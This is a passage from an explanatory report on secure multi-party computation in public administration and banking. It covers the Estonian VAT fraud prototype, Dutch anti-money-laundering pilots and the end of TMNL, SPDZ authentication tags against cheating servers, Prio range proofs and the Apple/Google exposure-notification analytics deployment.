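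The contract's promises make collusion less likely, but they could also bring the hosts under the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed a new GDPR article on pseudonymised data. Under this proposal, data could be personal for the organisation responsible for them and for its processors, meaning those who handle data on its behalf, but not for an independent recipient without the means to identify anyone. The finance ministry's IT centre was officially the processor of the Estonian tax data, so its shares of those data would probably count as personal. A regulator might also treat the other two hosts as processors, because they computed under a contract with the education ministry.

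The proposal is not yet law. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun when the Council announced it, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the draft guidelines the EU's data protection authorities issued in July 2026 also make the answer depend on who holds the data and what that holder can realistically do with them.

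Courts have since been cautious about narrowing the law. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) discusses a case in which hackers stole payment card numbers, mostly without names, from a British retailer. The UK Court of Appeal ruled that the retailer had to protect the data whether or not the thieves could identify the cardholders. In France, the highest administrative court held that two medical databases contained personal data even though patients appeared only as codes, because details such as age, illness and dates of visits could single them out. A share contains no such details, so the French ruling gives little reason against treating shares differently. The British ruling suggests that an agency must still secure its data even if they are meaningless to others.

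The judgment therefore does not settle the status of secret shares. An independent host with no lawful or practical way to obtain the other shares has a better argument than before that it holds no personal data. The agencies that supply the records still process personal data when they collect and split them, and the results can also be personal data if they describe very few people. Wiewiórowski's *Secure multi-party computation*, which he wrote as head of the EDPS after an October 2025 event on MPC, lists as open questions who is responsible when nobody can see the data and whether the output is personal data. A host might share that responsibility even if it never sees personal data. The Open Data Institute's *Modern PETs and confidential computing no way out from GDPR obligations* points to earlier CJEU rulings that made organisations responsible for processing even though they had no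 access to the data.

### A tax fraud system that the tax board turned down

Cybernetica also tried to interest the tax board in using MPC to detect evasion of value-added tax (VAT). A company pays VAT on the difference between what it charges and what it pays its suppliers, so it can evade tax by hiding sales. The tax board estimated in 2013 that Estonia was losing more than 220 million euros a year in unpaid VAT. A proposed law would have required companies to report their transactions with any partner with whom they did more than 1,000 euros of business in a month.

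Companies objected to the extra work and to the risk of a leak. The Estonian Traders Association warned that tax officers often changed jobs and that one could copy the database to use later in business. In December 2013 the president blocked the law, objecting to the burden on companies and to a database of almost all of Estonia's business secrets.

Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe their prototype in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*. Companies would split their invoices into shares and send the shares to three servers, run by the tax board, the Traders Association and a registry centre under the Ministry of Justice. The tax board would learn only which companies looked suspicious and could then ask for their records.

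The prototype ran three checks. The first compared what the seller and buyer reported about their trade. If company A declares sales of 40,000 euros to company B, but B declares purchases of 55,000 euros from A, the system flags B. The second looked for companies whose listed invoices made up too little of their total declared sales, for example less than 30%. The third marked the trading partners of a flagged company as possible risks, so A would be marked too. Because two companies report each sale, the first check also tests whether the inputs are true, though it misses sales that both leave out.

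The developers tested the system on invented data for up to 2,000 companies. They estimated from these tests that it could process a month of Estonian business, about 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, in ten days on hardware costing about 20,000 euros. The tax board processed its VAT returns in three days at the time. The slower speed caused some concern, but ten days would still have met the requirement to finish each month's data before the next month's arrived.

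The risk analysts' more basic objection was that MPC hides the data, but every server has to know the program it is running. The Traders Association would therefore have learned exactly what made the tax board suspicious, which the board usually kept secret. Cybernetica argued that openness would help companies accept the system. The tax board's director general agreed that it fitted his aim of making taxpayers feel more responsible, but said sharing the algorithms would require significant changes to how the board analysed risk. A form of MPC that also hid the program was too slow.

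Meanwhile, the government revised the law to give companies more time and answer their other concerns, and the president did not block it again. The tax board then developed an unencrypted system for late 2014. Because the revised law removed the need for the MPC version, it is hard to tell whether the analysts' objection alone would have stopped it. As with the Massachusetts workforce reports, the government could compel companies to hand over readable data once the political dispute was over.

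### Real records in Allegheny County

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Privacy-Preserved Data Sharing for Evidence-Based Policy Decisions* describes an American test on real administrative records. The think tank obtained more than two million records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in five datasets on homelessness, mental health services, deaths, family interventions and imprisonment. It asked, among other questions, what proportion of people serving jail sentences and what proportion of suicide victims had received publicly funded mental health services.

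The team ran the same analyses on Jana, an MPC system developed under a US defence research programme, and on FIDES, which used a secure enclave in an Intel processor. Both gave results consistent with conventional analysis. For queries on nearly 200,000 records, Jana took nearly three hours and FIDES took a tenth of a second, making it about 100,000 times faster. An agency willing to trust the processor's manufacturer would have little reason to choose an MPC system that slow.

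The county's human services department supplied the data under a confidentiality agreement, so the project did not have to overcome a refusal to share. The project showed that MPC could give correct answers on messy government records, but the Bipartisan Policy Center itself concluded that the technology needed more work before agencies could use it widely. There is no sign that the county adopted either system for routine work. Massachusetts has come closer to that, using MPC in the analysis stage of its 2025 and 2026 workforce reports.

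## Searching for fraud and credit risk across banks

Like the Estonian agencies, banks hold records that would show more if combined. Criminals launder money, or disguise where it came from, by moving it through accounts at several banks. Each bank sees the payments its own customers make and receive, but not where the money was before or where it goes next. An estimated €16 billion is laundered in the Netherlands each year (AML Intelligence, 2023).

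*Secure Multiparty PageRank Algorithm for Collaborative Fraud Detection* (Sangers, van Heesch and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan fraud that is hard for one bank to detect. A man who wants a loan opens an account for a fake company, which pays him a salary every month. He returns the money to the company, which uses the same few thousand euros to pay his next salary. To his own bank, the payments look like ordinary wages. Someone who saw the whole payment network would notice that the company's account doesn't behave like a real company's, but that account may be at another bank.

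### What stops banks from pooling their records

Sangers, Wiggerman and Worm explain in *Collaborative fraud detection using secure multiparty computation* that competition and privacy rules strictly limit what banks can share, especially data about customers. A bank owes its customers confidentiality and could lose their trust by sharing their data. A competitor could also use the bank's records to identify customers worth poaching. Data protection law requires a legal basis for handling personal payment data, and almost all the people in a bank's records have done nothing wrong.

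Banks must also avoid alerting suspects, because EU law forbids them from telling clients that they have been reported. Even asking another bank about a client reveals whom the bank suspects. Sangers, van Heesch and colleagues wrote that regulations often prohibit banks from handing all their data to a consultancy instead, and that doing so is usually expensive.

### Following an imaginary coin between accounts

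The Dutch research institute TNO worked with ABN AMRO, Rabobank and ING on a way to analyse their combined payment network without pooling the data. They used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. It can be pictured as a coin that moves from account to account, each time to a random account that the current holder has paid. In 15% of moves, or whenever the holder has paid nobody, the coin instead jumps to a random account in the whole network. An account's PageRank is the share of time the coin spends there. Earlier research had found that PageRank, together with other measures, helped to separate fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

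The calculation mostly adds numbers and multiplies them by numbers that one of the banks knows, such as how many accounts its own customer has paid. The banks can therefore use a simple form of homomorphic encryption that allows only these operations and is much faster than general schemes. Each bank updates its own accounts using encrypted values from the others, and the process repeats 50 times. Each bank holds only part of the key, so all of them must take part in decryption. The protocol has semi-honest security, which assumes that every bank follows the steps, and it keeps a bank's data secret even if all the others collude.

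The banks wanted new values every month, so a run had to finish within about 15 days and preferably within one. Sangers and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated networks of at most about 16,000 accounts, with one machine doing every bank's computations. From these tests they estimated that three banks with ten million accounts each would need about 11 days, or just under one day with faster software. The second estimate is probably too low because it assumes encrypted numbers of 2,048 bits, but the scheme produces numbers twice as long, which would double the time needed to send them.

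The researchers also assumed that every account in the network belonged to a participating bank. Real customers also pay people at banks outside the network and abroad, and those payments would have required a different approach. The paper left tests on real payments for later.

### Spreading risk scores from one bank to another

TNO, ABN AMRO and Rabobank then tried a more direct method in a project called MPC4AML. Banks give their customers risk scores, which they do not want to show competitors. But ABN AMRO explained in Finextra's *Rabobank and ABN Amro target privacy-friendly data analysis* that a bank would like to watch a low-risk client more closely if that client receives money from high-risk clients at other banks. The researchers spread the scores along the payments without decrypting them.

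Suppose Bank 1 has accounts A and B, and Bank 2 has accounts C and D. Bank 1 gives A a score of 80 out of 100, perhaps because A deposits a lot of cash. The other accounts start at 0. In one month, A sends C €9,000, D sends C €3,000, and C sends B €8,000. In each round, an account's new score is half its old score plus half the average score of the accounts that paid it, weighted by amount. An account that received nothing keeps its score.

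| Account | Bank | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three quarters of C's money came from A, so the average score of the accounts that paid C is 60, and C's score rises to 30. In the second round C rises to 45, and B, which got all its money from C, rises to 15. On its own, Bank 1 would have seen only that B received €8,000 from an unknown account at another bank. It could not have known that most of the money probably came from its own customer A.

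Neither bank sees the scores while they spread. Bank 1 sends Bank 2 A's encrypted score of 80. Bank 2 multiplies it by 3, because A paid C three times as much as D did, then adds D's encrypted score and four times C's own encrypted score. The result is an encrypted 240, which is eight times C's new score of 30. Bank 2 sends this to Bank 1, which uses it in the same way to update B's score. At the end, the banks combine their parts of the key so that each can read only its own customers' scores, and they divide out the extra factors.

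A bank's method of scoring customers also stays private, because only the scores enter the protocol. In the Estonian VAT prototype, by contrast, the hosts would have seen the tax board's checks.

The output can still reveal what the encryption hides. Bank 2 knows that C and D started at 0 and that three quarters of C's money came from A. Only a starting score of 80 for A would bring C to 45 after two rounds, so Bank 2 can work out the score Bank 1 wanted to keep secret. Bank 2 could not have done this if C had received money from hundreds of accounts at several banks, but many accounts have only a few sources of income.

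### What the researchers tested

*Privacy-Preserving Anti-Money Laundering Using Secure Multi-Party Computation* (van Egmond, Dunning and colleagues, 2024) tested the usefulness of the scores and the speed of the encrypted calculation separately. The test of whether spreading the scores helped used real data from one large Dutch bank, without MPC, and based the starting scores on how much cash an account handled. When the method was set to find 20% of the unusual accounts, 15% of the accounts it flagged were unusual without spreading, compared with 40% with spreading. If there were 1,000 unusual accounts, finding 200 of them would mean investigating about 500 accounts with spreading, instead of about 1,330 without it.

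The researchers measured speed by simulating three banks on one server. Two rounds on 200,000 transactions took less than three hours, and the time grew in proportion to the number of transactions. Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light* reported that the five banks behind another Dutch project handled 27 million payments a day. At the measured speed, processing one day's payments would take up to 17 days, although banks could use more machines and combine repeated payments between the same accounts.

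The improvement from 15% to 40% is large enough to matter to a bank that pays staff to investigate alerts. But it came from one bank's data, so it does not show how much banks would gain by tracing money between them. Measuring that would require real payment data from at least two banks.

### Pilots that sound like deployments

Some descriptions of the Dutch work imply that banks already rely on it. Communications of the ACM wrote that banks "are starting to use" MPC to detect suspicious payments, but the project it described was a pilot. A press release, *Rabobank and ABN AMRO make money laundering harder through AI* (PONT Data & Privacy, February 2024), says the technique allows the two banks to analyse money laundering jointly. This describes what the software can do, and the release gives no number of alerts or start date for routine use.

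The participants themselves described the work more modestly. ABN AMRO reported good initial results on synthetic data (invented records with the same statistical properties as real ones). van Egmond, Rooijakkers and Sangers described MPC4AML as feasibility research, and TNO refers to pilots and proofs of concept. There is no sign that the system went into production, whereas J.P. Morgan reported that Prime Match was in daily use.

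Other examples show interest in MPC, but none documents a bank that used it on its customers' records and acted on the result. In 2022 Oracle and Duality Technologies were building a tool that would let one bank query another without revealing what it had asked, which would reduce the risk of alerting a suspect. *Collaborative Fraud Detection on Large Scale Graph Using Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2024) presents a method for catching fraudsters who attack several platforms with the same resources. China's central bank issued a technical standard for MPC in finance in 2020.

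### The Dutch banks that pooled their data

In July 2020 ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), which searched their combined payments without MPC. The banks sent it payment records with codes in place of the clients' identities. To follow money from one bank to another, TMNL needed each account to have the same code in every bank's records. When it found a suspicious pattern, it sent an alert to the bank concerned, which could decipher the codes and investigate.

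A July 2022 Wall Street Journal article, republished as i-AML's *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes*, gives the most detailed account of the results. TMNL had about 70 employees and had sent the banks around 2,000 alerts. Some led to reports to the Dutch financial intelligence unit, the government office that receives reports of suspicious payments, and then to police investigations. In an early pilot, TMNL and the authorities mapped a complex laundering network in two days instead of three weeks. The head of the intelligence unit praised the work.

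TMNL's chief executive, Norbert Siegers, also said that it had not yet developed a way to measure outcomes. Without knowing how many alerts proved correct, or how many of those cases a bank would have found alone, we cannot tell how much the pooling added. TMNL was also limited to business clients, because privacy law protects individuals more strongly.

### How far the law ended TMNL

TMNL started before Dutch law allowed the full-scale joint monitoring it was meant to do. The anti-money-laundering act prohibited banks from outsourcing transaction monitoring, and the founders expected the law to change (Finextra, *Dutch banks to create AML transaction monitoring utility*). The government proposed such a change, but the data protection authority called the approach a "banking dragnet", according to PONT Data & Privacy's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak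 Nederlandse banken* (2024). Parliament declared the bill controversial, and in 2024 the government split it and postponed the outsourcing clauses (De Brauw, 2024).

Meanwhile, the EU agreed a new anti-money-laundering regulation. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* explains that the regulation lets banks share data only on high-risk customers, whereas TMNL took in data on customers of every risk level. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reported that the banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation. They planned to look for another model that would comply.

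The law was probably the main reason the banks stopped, since they cited it themselves and nobody reported a technical failure. But the regulation would not apply until July 2027, so it did not force them to stop in 2024. They chose not to spend another three years on a system that would then have to change. The lack of measured results probably made this decision easier.

The Dutch ban was a more immediate problem. According to *Human Rights in Finance Sues Dutch Central Bank Over AML*, in L33tz, the campaign group cites a legal opinion that the outsourcing was a criminal offence. The group asked the central bank in April 2024 to stop TMNL, and later sued the bank for not enforcing the law. It also claimed that TMNL had processed the data of more than 10 billion people, which is more than the world's population. The group may have confused people with payments, since the five banks handle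 9.8 billion payments a year.

MPC might have resolved some of the objections, because with encrypted risk scores each bank would have monitored its own clients and no company would have held everyone's payments. Lawyers could still have argued about whether this was outsourcing and whether encrypted data about an innocent client count as personal data. The second question is as unsettled for ciphertexts as for secret shares. MPC would also not have resolved the objection that the banks were searching the payments of people nobody suspected.

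### What Article 75 will allow from July 2027

Article 75 of the EU regulation allows banks and other institutions with anti-money-laundering duties to form partnerships for sharing information. The European Commission's original proposal did not mention sharing between these institutions. The Dutch finance minister explained in a 2024 letter to parliament, *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering*, that the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany had wanted each country to decide for itself whether to allow joint facilities. The European Parliament insisted on one rule for the whole EU, and only the Netherlands still wanted the national option.

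The minister's letter describes three safeguards. Partners may share transaction data only about specific groups of customers. Before a partnership starts, supervisors must check that it meets the conditions of the regulation and the GDPR. The partners must also take technical measures, such as replacing names with codes. Member states can add safeguards, but not ones so strict that partnerships become impossible.

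For the two banks in the example, this could mean that Bank 1 is allowed to tell Bank 2 about A, its high-risk customer. Bank 2 would then have a reason to examine C. But Bank 2 might not be allowed to share C's payment to B until it had classified C as risky too, so the banks would trace the money one step at a time. TMNL searched for patterns nobody had suspected yet, which requires data on ordinary customers. Dutch officials had previously considered limiting joint monitoring to high-risk clients, and expected that the limit would make monitoring less effective and perhaps unworkable for the banks.

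Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) concluded that the EU package appears to offer more room for cooperation than before. This is compatible with the end of TMNL, because the regulation gives banks a clear legal basis for sharing data, but covers less data than TMNL collected.

The Dutch Ministry of Finance's December 2025 progress report, *Voortgang nieuwe anti-witwasaanpak*, describes a pilot in which European financial intelligence units and banks exchange information about specific cases under existing law and look at what Article 75 could add. At the time, the Dutch central bank (DNB) and other supervisors were drafting guidance on the article, and the data protection authorities were preparing their own interpretation. The regulation applies from 10 July 2027, according to DNB's *European AML/CFT framework*.

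Banks have often shared data without MPC where governments already permit it. In Britain, seven banks gave data to the National Crime Agency and sent specialists to analyse it alongside the agency's staff. The National Law Review reported that the project, which went live in 2024, had confirmed eight new criminal networks. American law has allowed banks to share information about suspected money laundering since 2001, and about 2,500 banking users of Verafin's software can send one another requests through its portal. Nick Maxwell, who studied at least 15 such schemes worldwide, told the Wall Street Journal that technology was not the obstacle and that few countries had clear policies to support sharing.

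### Comparing farmers without showing their accounts

Banks also need outside information when they lend money. A Danish farmer with large debts may be a good risk if he runs his farm efficiently, but a bank with few farming customers has little to compare him with. *Confidential Benchmarking Based on Multiparty Computation* (Damgård, Damgård and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that compared a bank's customers with a consultancy's confidential data on other farms. The bank learned only a score, and the consultancy learned nothing about the customer.

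Suppose a farmer spends 60 on feed and 60 on labour to produce milk worth 100. The consultancy has data on two other farms, each of which produces milk worth 120. One spends 40 on feed and 80 on labour, and the other spends 80 on feed and 40 on labour. Neither divides its spending as the farmer does, but an equal mix of the two spends 60 on each and produces 120. The farmer produces 100 out of a possible 120, so his score is 83%. With many farms and more kinds of cost, finding the best mix is a linear programming problem, which requires many comparisons of hidden numbers.

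Two servers did the calculation on a database of about 2,500 records and returned each answer in about 25 seconds, fast enough for a loan officer. The protocol protected the data even if one server cheated. Sangers and colleagues later listed confidential benchmarking among the financial applications of MPC, but Damgård and colleagues built a prototype. It shows that the calculation was practical, but not that banks went on to base loans on it.

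With the farmer's permission, the bank could have asked the consultancy to score him. The consultancy would then have learned that a bank had doubts about him. If everyone accepted that, the bank did not need MPC. A bank could also have misused the encrypted version by submitting invented farms and using the scores to learn about the best farms in the database, much as a shop can probe an advertiser's list.

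### A proposal to add up the risks of the whole financial system

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed using MPC to warn of financial crises. The paper pointed out that before 2010 even institutions as important as AIG and Lehman Brothers did not have to report how much they had borrowed relative to their capital. Such figures are trade secrets, but regulators and investors mainly need the total for the industry.

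The protocol has no servers. Each pair of banks privately exchanges random numbers. Each bank adds the numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the ones it sent, and publishes the result. In the example with three banks, the arithmetic wraps around at 3.

| Bank | Secret figure | Received | Given | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 + 0.3 | 1.4 + 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 + 2.9 | 1.1 + 2.3 | 1.1 |
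| 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 + 2.3 | 0.3 + 2.9 | 1.5 |

The published numbers add up to 3.6, which counts as 0.6, the correct total. Every random number cancels out because one bank adds it and another subtracts it. But if a bank fails to publish its number, its random numbers do not cancel and the others learn nothing.

Running the protocol twice measures how concentrated a market is. If three banks hold positions of 50, 30 and 20, the first run gives a total of 100. Each bank then squares its share of the total, and a second run adds 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 to get 0.38. The closer this number is to 1, the more the market depends on a single institution. According to Abbe and colleagues, this kind of index could have helped reveal AIG's unusually large position in credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's default.

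The researchers demonstrated the method on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010, using figures the Federal Reserve had already published. Because the figures were public, the demonstration could not show whether banks would agree to enter confidential ones. The researchers expected banks to adopt the method quickly because it cost so little, but there is no public sign that any bank or regulator did.

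Abbe and colleagues proposed keeping the usual random inspections and severe penalties to deter false inputs. They also argued that privacy would make banks more honest, because a bank whose figure stays secret gains nothing by lying but still risks its reputation.

This argument works for a healthy bank that only wants to hide its strategy from competitors. A bank in trouble might want the total to look low to avoid alarming investors, and it is less likely to be caught entering a false figure because nobody else can see it. An inspector would have to compare the figure with the bank's books, so a regulator would still need the power to demand those records.

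## Protection against participants who cheat

A failing bank can cheat by entering a false figure into a joint calculation, a server by altering its shares, and two servers by secretly combining theirs. Cryptography offers different protection in each case.

| Kind of cheating | Example | What cryptography can do |
|---|---|---|
| A server departs from the protocol | It announces an altered share | Detect the change and stop the computation |
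| Servers collude | Two servers combine their shares | Raise the number of servers that must collude, but not detect collusion |
| A participant enters false data | An employer understates its pay | Reject values that break agreed limits or lack a valid signature, but not recognise a plausible lie |

The beet auction, the Boston wage survey and the Estonian study of students had only semi-honest security and relied on contracts, reputations and shared interests to keep the organisations honest.

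### Tags that expose an altered share

In the earlier addition example, server 3 could have published 9,990 instead of 9,890, making the total 1,135 instead of 1,035. Nobody could have noticed, because any number is a plausible share.

The SPDZ family of protocols closes this gap. Ivan Damgård, one of the beet auction's cryptographers, published the original version with three colleagues in 2012. Each hidden value has a tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), equal to the value multiplied by a secret key. The servers hold only shares of the value, the tag and the key, so none of them knows the key.

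Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 101, the key is 17 and the hidden value is 30. The tag is 17 × 30 = 510, which wraps around to 5.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the value | 12 | 45 | 74 | 30 |
| Share of the key | 40 | 9 | 69 | 17 |
| Share of the tag | 60 | 88 | 59 | 5 |
| Check if the servers announce 30 | 72 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Check if the servers announce 34 | 13 | 85 | 36 | 33 |

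To reveal the value, the servers announce their shares of it and add them up. Each server then calculates a check number by multiplying the announced value by its share of the key and subtracting the product from its share of the tag. Server 1 gets 60 − 30 × 40 = −1,140, which counts as 72. If the announced value is right, the three check numbers add up to 0.

Suppose server 3 wants to raise the result by 4 and announces 78 instead of 74. The value becomes 34 and the check gives 33, so the other servers know something is wrong. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020) explains that a change goes unnoticed only if the cheater also changes the tag to match. Server 3 would have to add 4 × 17 = 68 to its check number, but it doesn't know the 17, so it can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. If the arithmetic wraps around at a 64-bit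 prime, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion.

If server 3 saw 13 and 85 before announcing its own check number, it could announce 3 to make the sum 101, which counts as 0. To prevent this, each server first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes its check number without revealing it.

The tags stay valid during a calculation, so the servers can run a long calculation and check everything at the end. The tag of a sum is the sum of the tags, and the servers can update the tags during a multiplication if the prepared triple of random numbers also has tags. *Blockchain-Enabled Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Group Purchasing for Energy Plans* (2025) describes how to check many values at once. The servers multiply each check number by a fresh random number and test only the sum. Without the random numbers, a cheater could raise one value by 4 and lower another by 4, and the errors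 would cancel out.

The method needs arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number such as 101. Computer arithmetic normally wraps around at a power of two, where the tags are much weaker. If it wraps around at 16 and a server adds 8 to a value, the tag should change by 8 times the key. When the key is even, as it is half the time, that change is a multiple of 16 and counts as 0, so the server can leave the tag alone without being detected. Newer versions fix this by using longer numbers, which increases the traffic.

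### Checking what the servers prepare in advance

Tags do not show whether a triple was correct when it was made. Suppose a cheating server prepares a = 4, b = 9 and c = 37 instead of 36. All three numbers can have valid tags, but with this triple the servers would calculate 6 × 7 as 43. The servers therefore prepare extra triples to use as tests. They combine two triples with a random number in a calculation that gives 0 if both are correct and almost never otherwise, then discard one of the triples.

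Yao's two-party method needs a different defence, because one party encrypts the whole calculation and the other carries it out. The first party could substitute another calculation, for example one that outputs the second party's secret. To prevent this, the first party has to send many encrypted copies of the calculation. The second party picks some at random, has the first party open them, and runs the rest only if the opened copies are correct. De Viti and colleagues explain that at least 40 copies are needed to keep the chance of successful cheating to about one in a trillion. Parties that repeat the same calculation many times need fewer copies for each run.

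When a check fails, the honest servers stop, so they don't accept a wrong result. But the cheater may already know the answer, because it received the others' shares before the check. In SPDZ the honest servers also cannot tell who cheated, so a cheater can ruin one run after another. Some newer protocols identify at least one cheater, which would let the others exclude or sue it.

### What malicious security costs

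De Viti and colleagues found that how much malicious security slowed a computation depended on the task. For sorting, a protocol with malicious security took a roughly constant multiple of its semi-honest counterpart's running time as the lists grew. For matrix multiplication, the gap widened with the size of the matrices. This is a problem for neural networks, whose calculations consist largely of matrix multiplications.

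In tests with two to eight servers, adding servers slowed a protocol with SPDZ-style tags much more than the same kind of protocol without them, because the tags require extra messages between every pair of servers. Protocols that withstand cheating by a majority of the servers could run short of network capacity unless the calculation was mostly addition and multiplication.

Even among protocols with malicious security, a poor choice can greatly increase running time. When sorting 1,024 numbers, some of these protocols sent less data than the fastest one but took about 35 times as long.

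These measurements probably understate the slowdown for servers in different organisations. The machines were in one cluster, connected at 1 to 20 gigabits per second, and the researchers limited the connection's capacity but did not increase the delay between messages. Such delays slowed the Estonian study, and they could slow protocols that protect against cheating even more, because these often add rounds of messages. Still, the Danish auction, which ran once a year and took half an hour, could probably have used a slower protocol.

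### When servers secretly combine their shares

Malicious security does not prevent collusion. Two servers can follow every step, pass every check, and then copy their shares to each other. The remaining servers would see only the messages they expected. The two servers can also do this years later, because no server can prove that it has deleted its shares.

Designers can only choose how many servers it takes to read the data. Requiring more servers makes collusion harder, but it also makes the system more fragile.

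| Servers | Shares needed to read the data | Colluding servers it withstands | Shares that can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Collusion above the threshold can compromise the correctness of the result as well as the secrecy of the data. In a three-server protocol that assumes an honest majority, two colluding servers can usually recover both the data and the secret key used to compute the authentication tags, then forge a result that passes every check.

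De Viti and colleagues recommend using the fewest servers that protect against the threat, because running time and network traffic often grow faster than the number of servers. Extra servers help only if their operators are independent. Five servers run by five departments of the same ministry might offer less protection than two run by a company and its trade union.

Every group of computing parties large enough to read the data should therefore include at least one organisation that would be harmed if the data came out. The beet auction did not meet this condition, because Danisco and the research project could together have read the bids without the growers' association. If recovering a bid had taken all three shares, the association could have protected its members on its own, but any of the three organisations could then have stopped the auction by refusing to take part.

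Opposed interests can also change. Danisco's sugar business, for example, had a new owner little more than a year after the first auction. Contracts can add some protection, as in Estonia, but a penalty for collusion deters only organisations that expect to be found out, for example through a leak or a whistle-blower.

### Proving that a hidden value is 0 or 1

Tags ensure that the servers compute correctly on the participants' inputs, but they do not check whether those inputs are valid. For example, a million phones might each report 1 if something happened and 0 if it did not, and the servers might add up the hidden answers. A single tampered phone could report 5,000,000 and make the total worthless.

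Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh developed at Stanford in 2017, prevents participants from submitting values outside agreed limits. Each participant sends shares of its value to two or more servers, together with a proof that the value is within them. The servers check the proof without seeing the value.

A number x is 0 or 1 exactly when x × (x − 1) = 0. For x = 5, the product is 20. The servers could do this multiplication on shares, but they would need a fresh triple for every value from every phone. In Prio, the phone does the multiplication instead and proves it did so correctly.

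Two straight lines on a graph, A and B, each have their own random height at position 0. At position 1, A has height x and B has height x − 1. Multiplying the two heights at every position gives a curve whose height at position 1 is x × (x − 1), which is 0 for a valid x.

The phone sends the servers shares of x, of the two random heights, and of the curve's heights at positions 0 and 2. The servers set the curve's height at position 1 to 0, and these three points determine the whole curve. The servers then pick a random position, say 4, and check whether the two lines' heights there multiply to the curve's height.

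| | Honest phone, x = 1 | Tampered phone, x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Line A at positions 0 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 5 |
| Line B at positions 0 and 1 | 5 and 0 | 5 and 4 |
| Curve at positions 0, 1 and 2 | 15, 0 and 5 | 15, 0 and 21 |
| Line A at position 4 | −5 | 11 |
| Line B at position 4 | −15 | 1 |
| Product of the two lines | 75 | 11 |
| Curve at position 4 | 75 | 171 |

The tampered phone fails the check because the true curve has a height of 20 at position 1, where the servers require 0. Any curve that meets this requirement can match the true products at no more than two positions, so a check at a random position almost always exposes the cheating.

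Each server can compute its shares of the three heights at position 4 without communicating. For example, line A's height there is four times its height at position 1 minus three times its height at position 0. The servers then exchange only these shares. This reveals nothing about x, because another x with a different random starting height would have given the same −5. The servers never choose position 1, where line A's height is x.

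The method works for larger limits. A participant can prove that a number is between 0 and 7 by splitting it into three binary digits and proving that each is 0 or 1. The beet auction's designers also had a check on the form of hidden bids, but left it out.

### Counting exposure notifications during the pandemic

Apple and Google used Prio during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 they had built a system in which phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth and warned their owners if somebody nearby later reported an infection. Neither the companies nor the health authorities learned who had received a warning, so the authorities could not tell how well the system worked. *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA* (Hankus, 2023), a presentation for the American research organisation MITRE, listed "too much privacy" among the system's drawbacks for health authorities.

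Apple and Google therefore added Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA), which users had to agree to. Their 2021 paper of the same name describes how a report travelled from a phone to a health authority in the United States.

1. The phone turned each measurement into a row of zeros and ones. If the ranges were low, medium and high, a medium risk score became 0, 1, 0.
2. It flipped each digit with a chance of about 1 in 3,000, to add a little noise.
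3. It split the row into two shares and made a proof that every digit was 0 or 1. It encrypted one share for the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health, and the other for the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the free website certificates of Let's Encrypt.
4. It sent both to a server run by Apple or Google, which checked that the message came from a genuine device, removed the phone's internet address and passed on the encrypted shares.
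5. The institute and ISRG checked the proofs together, discarded reports that failed and added up their shares of the rest.
6. MITRE combined the two sums and showed the totals to the health authority.

With 100,000 phones, the noise would typically change a total by about six.

Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, an account published by ISRG, acknowledged that the privacy guarantee depended on the institute and ISRG not colluding. If they had colluded, they could have read individual reports almost exactly, but without the internet addresses, which only Apple and Google saw. To make it harder for anyone to reassemble the shares, the partners put one server in Amazon's cloud and the other in Google's.

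ENPA did not protect the totals against a dishonest server. MITRE compared the two lists of accepted reports and discarded a batch if they differed, but the sums had no authentication tags, so either server could have added 10,000 to its sum unnoticed. Prio guarantees secrecy as long as one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct total only if both are.

As in Boston and Estonia, hidden data made errors hard to find. Geoghegan wrote that corrupted intermediate results were designed to look the same as valid ones. A full test needed two phones and servers at three or more organisations, which shared neither a release process nor a calendar. The team also had to build versions of the phone software without the random noise.

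### How large the system became and why it stopped

In June 2021, ISRG reported that it had aggregated more than two billion measurements and that the system was running in eleven US states and Washington, D.C. By Hankus's 2023 presentation, sixteen American and five foreign jurisdictions had joined, and the total had reached 61.9 billion data points, including 3.7 billion from outside the United States. Each phone reported several measurements, so these totals are larger than the number of people. Geoghegan called it one of the largest deployments of MPC so far, which is plausible given these numbers.

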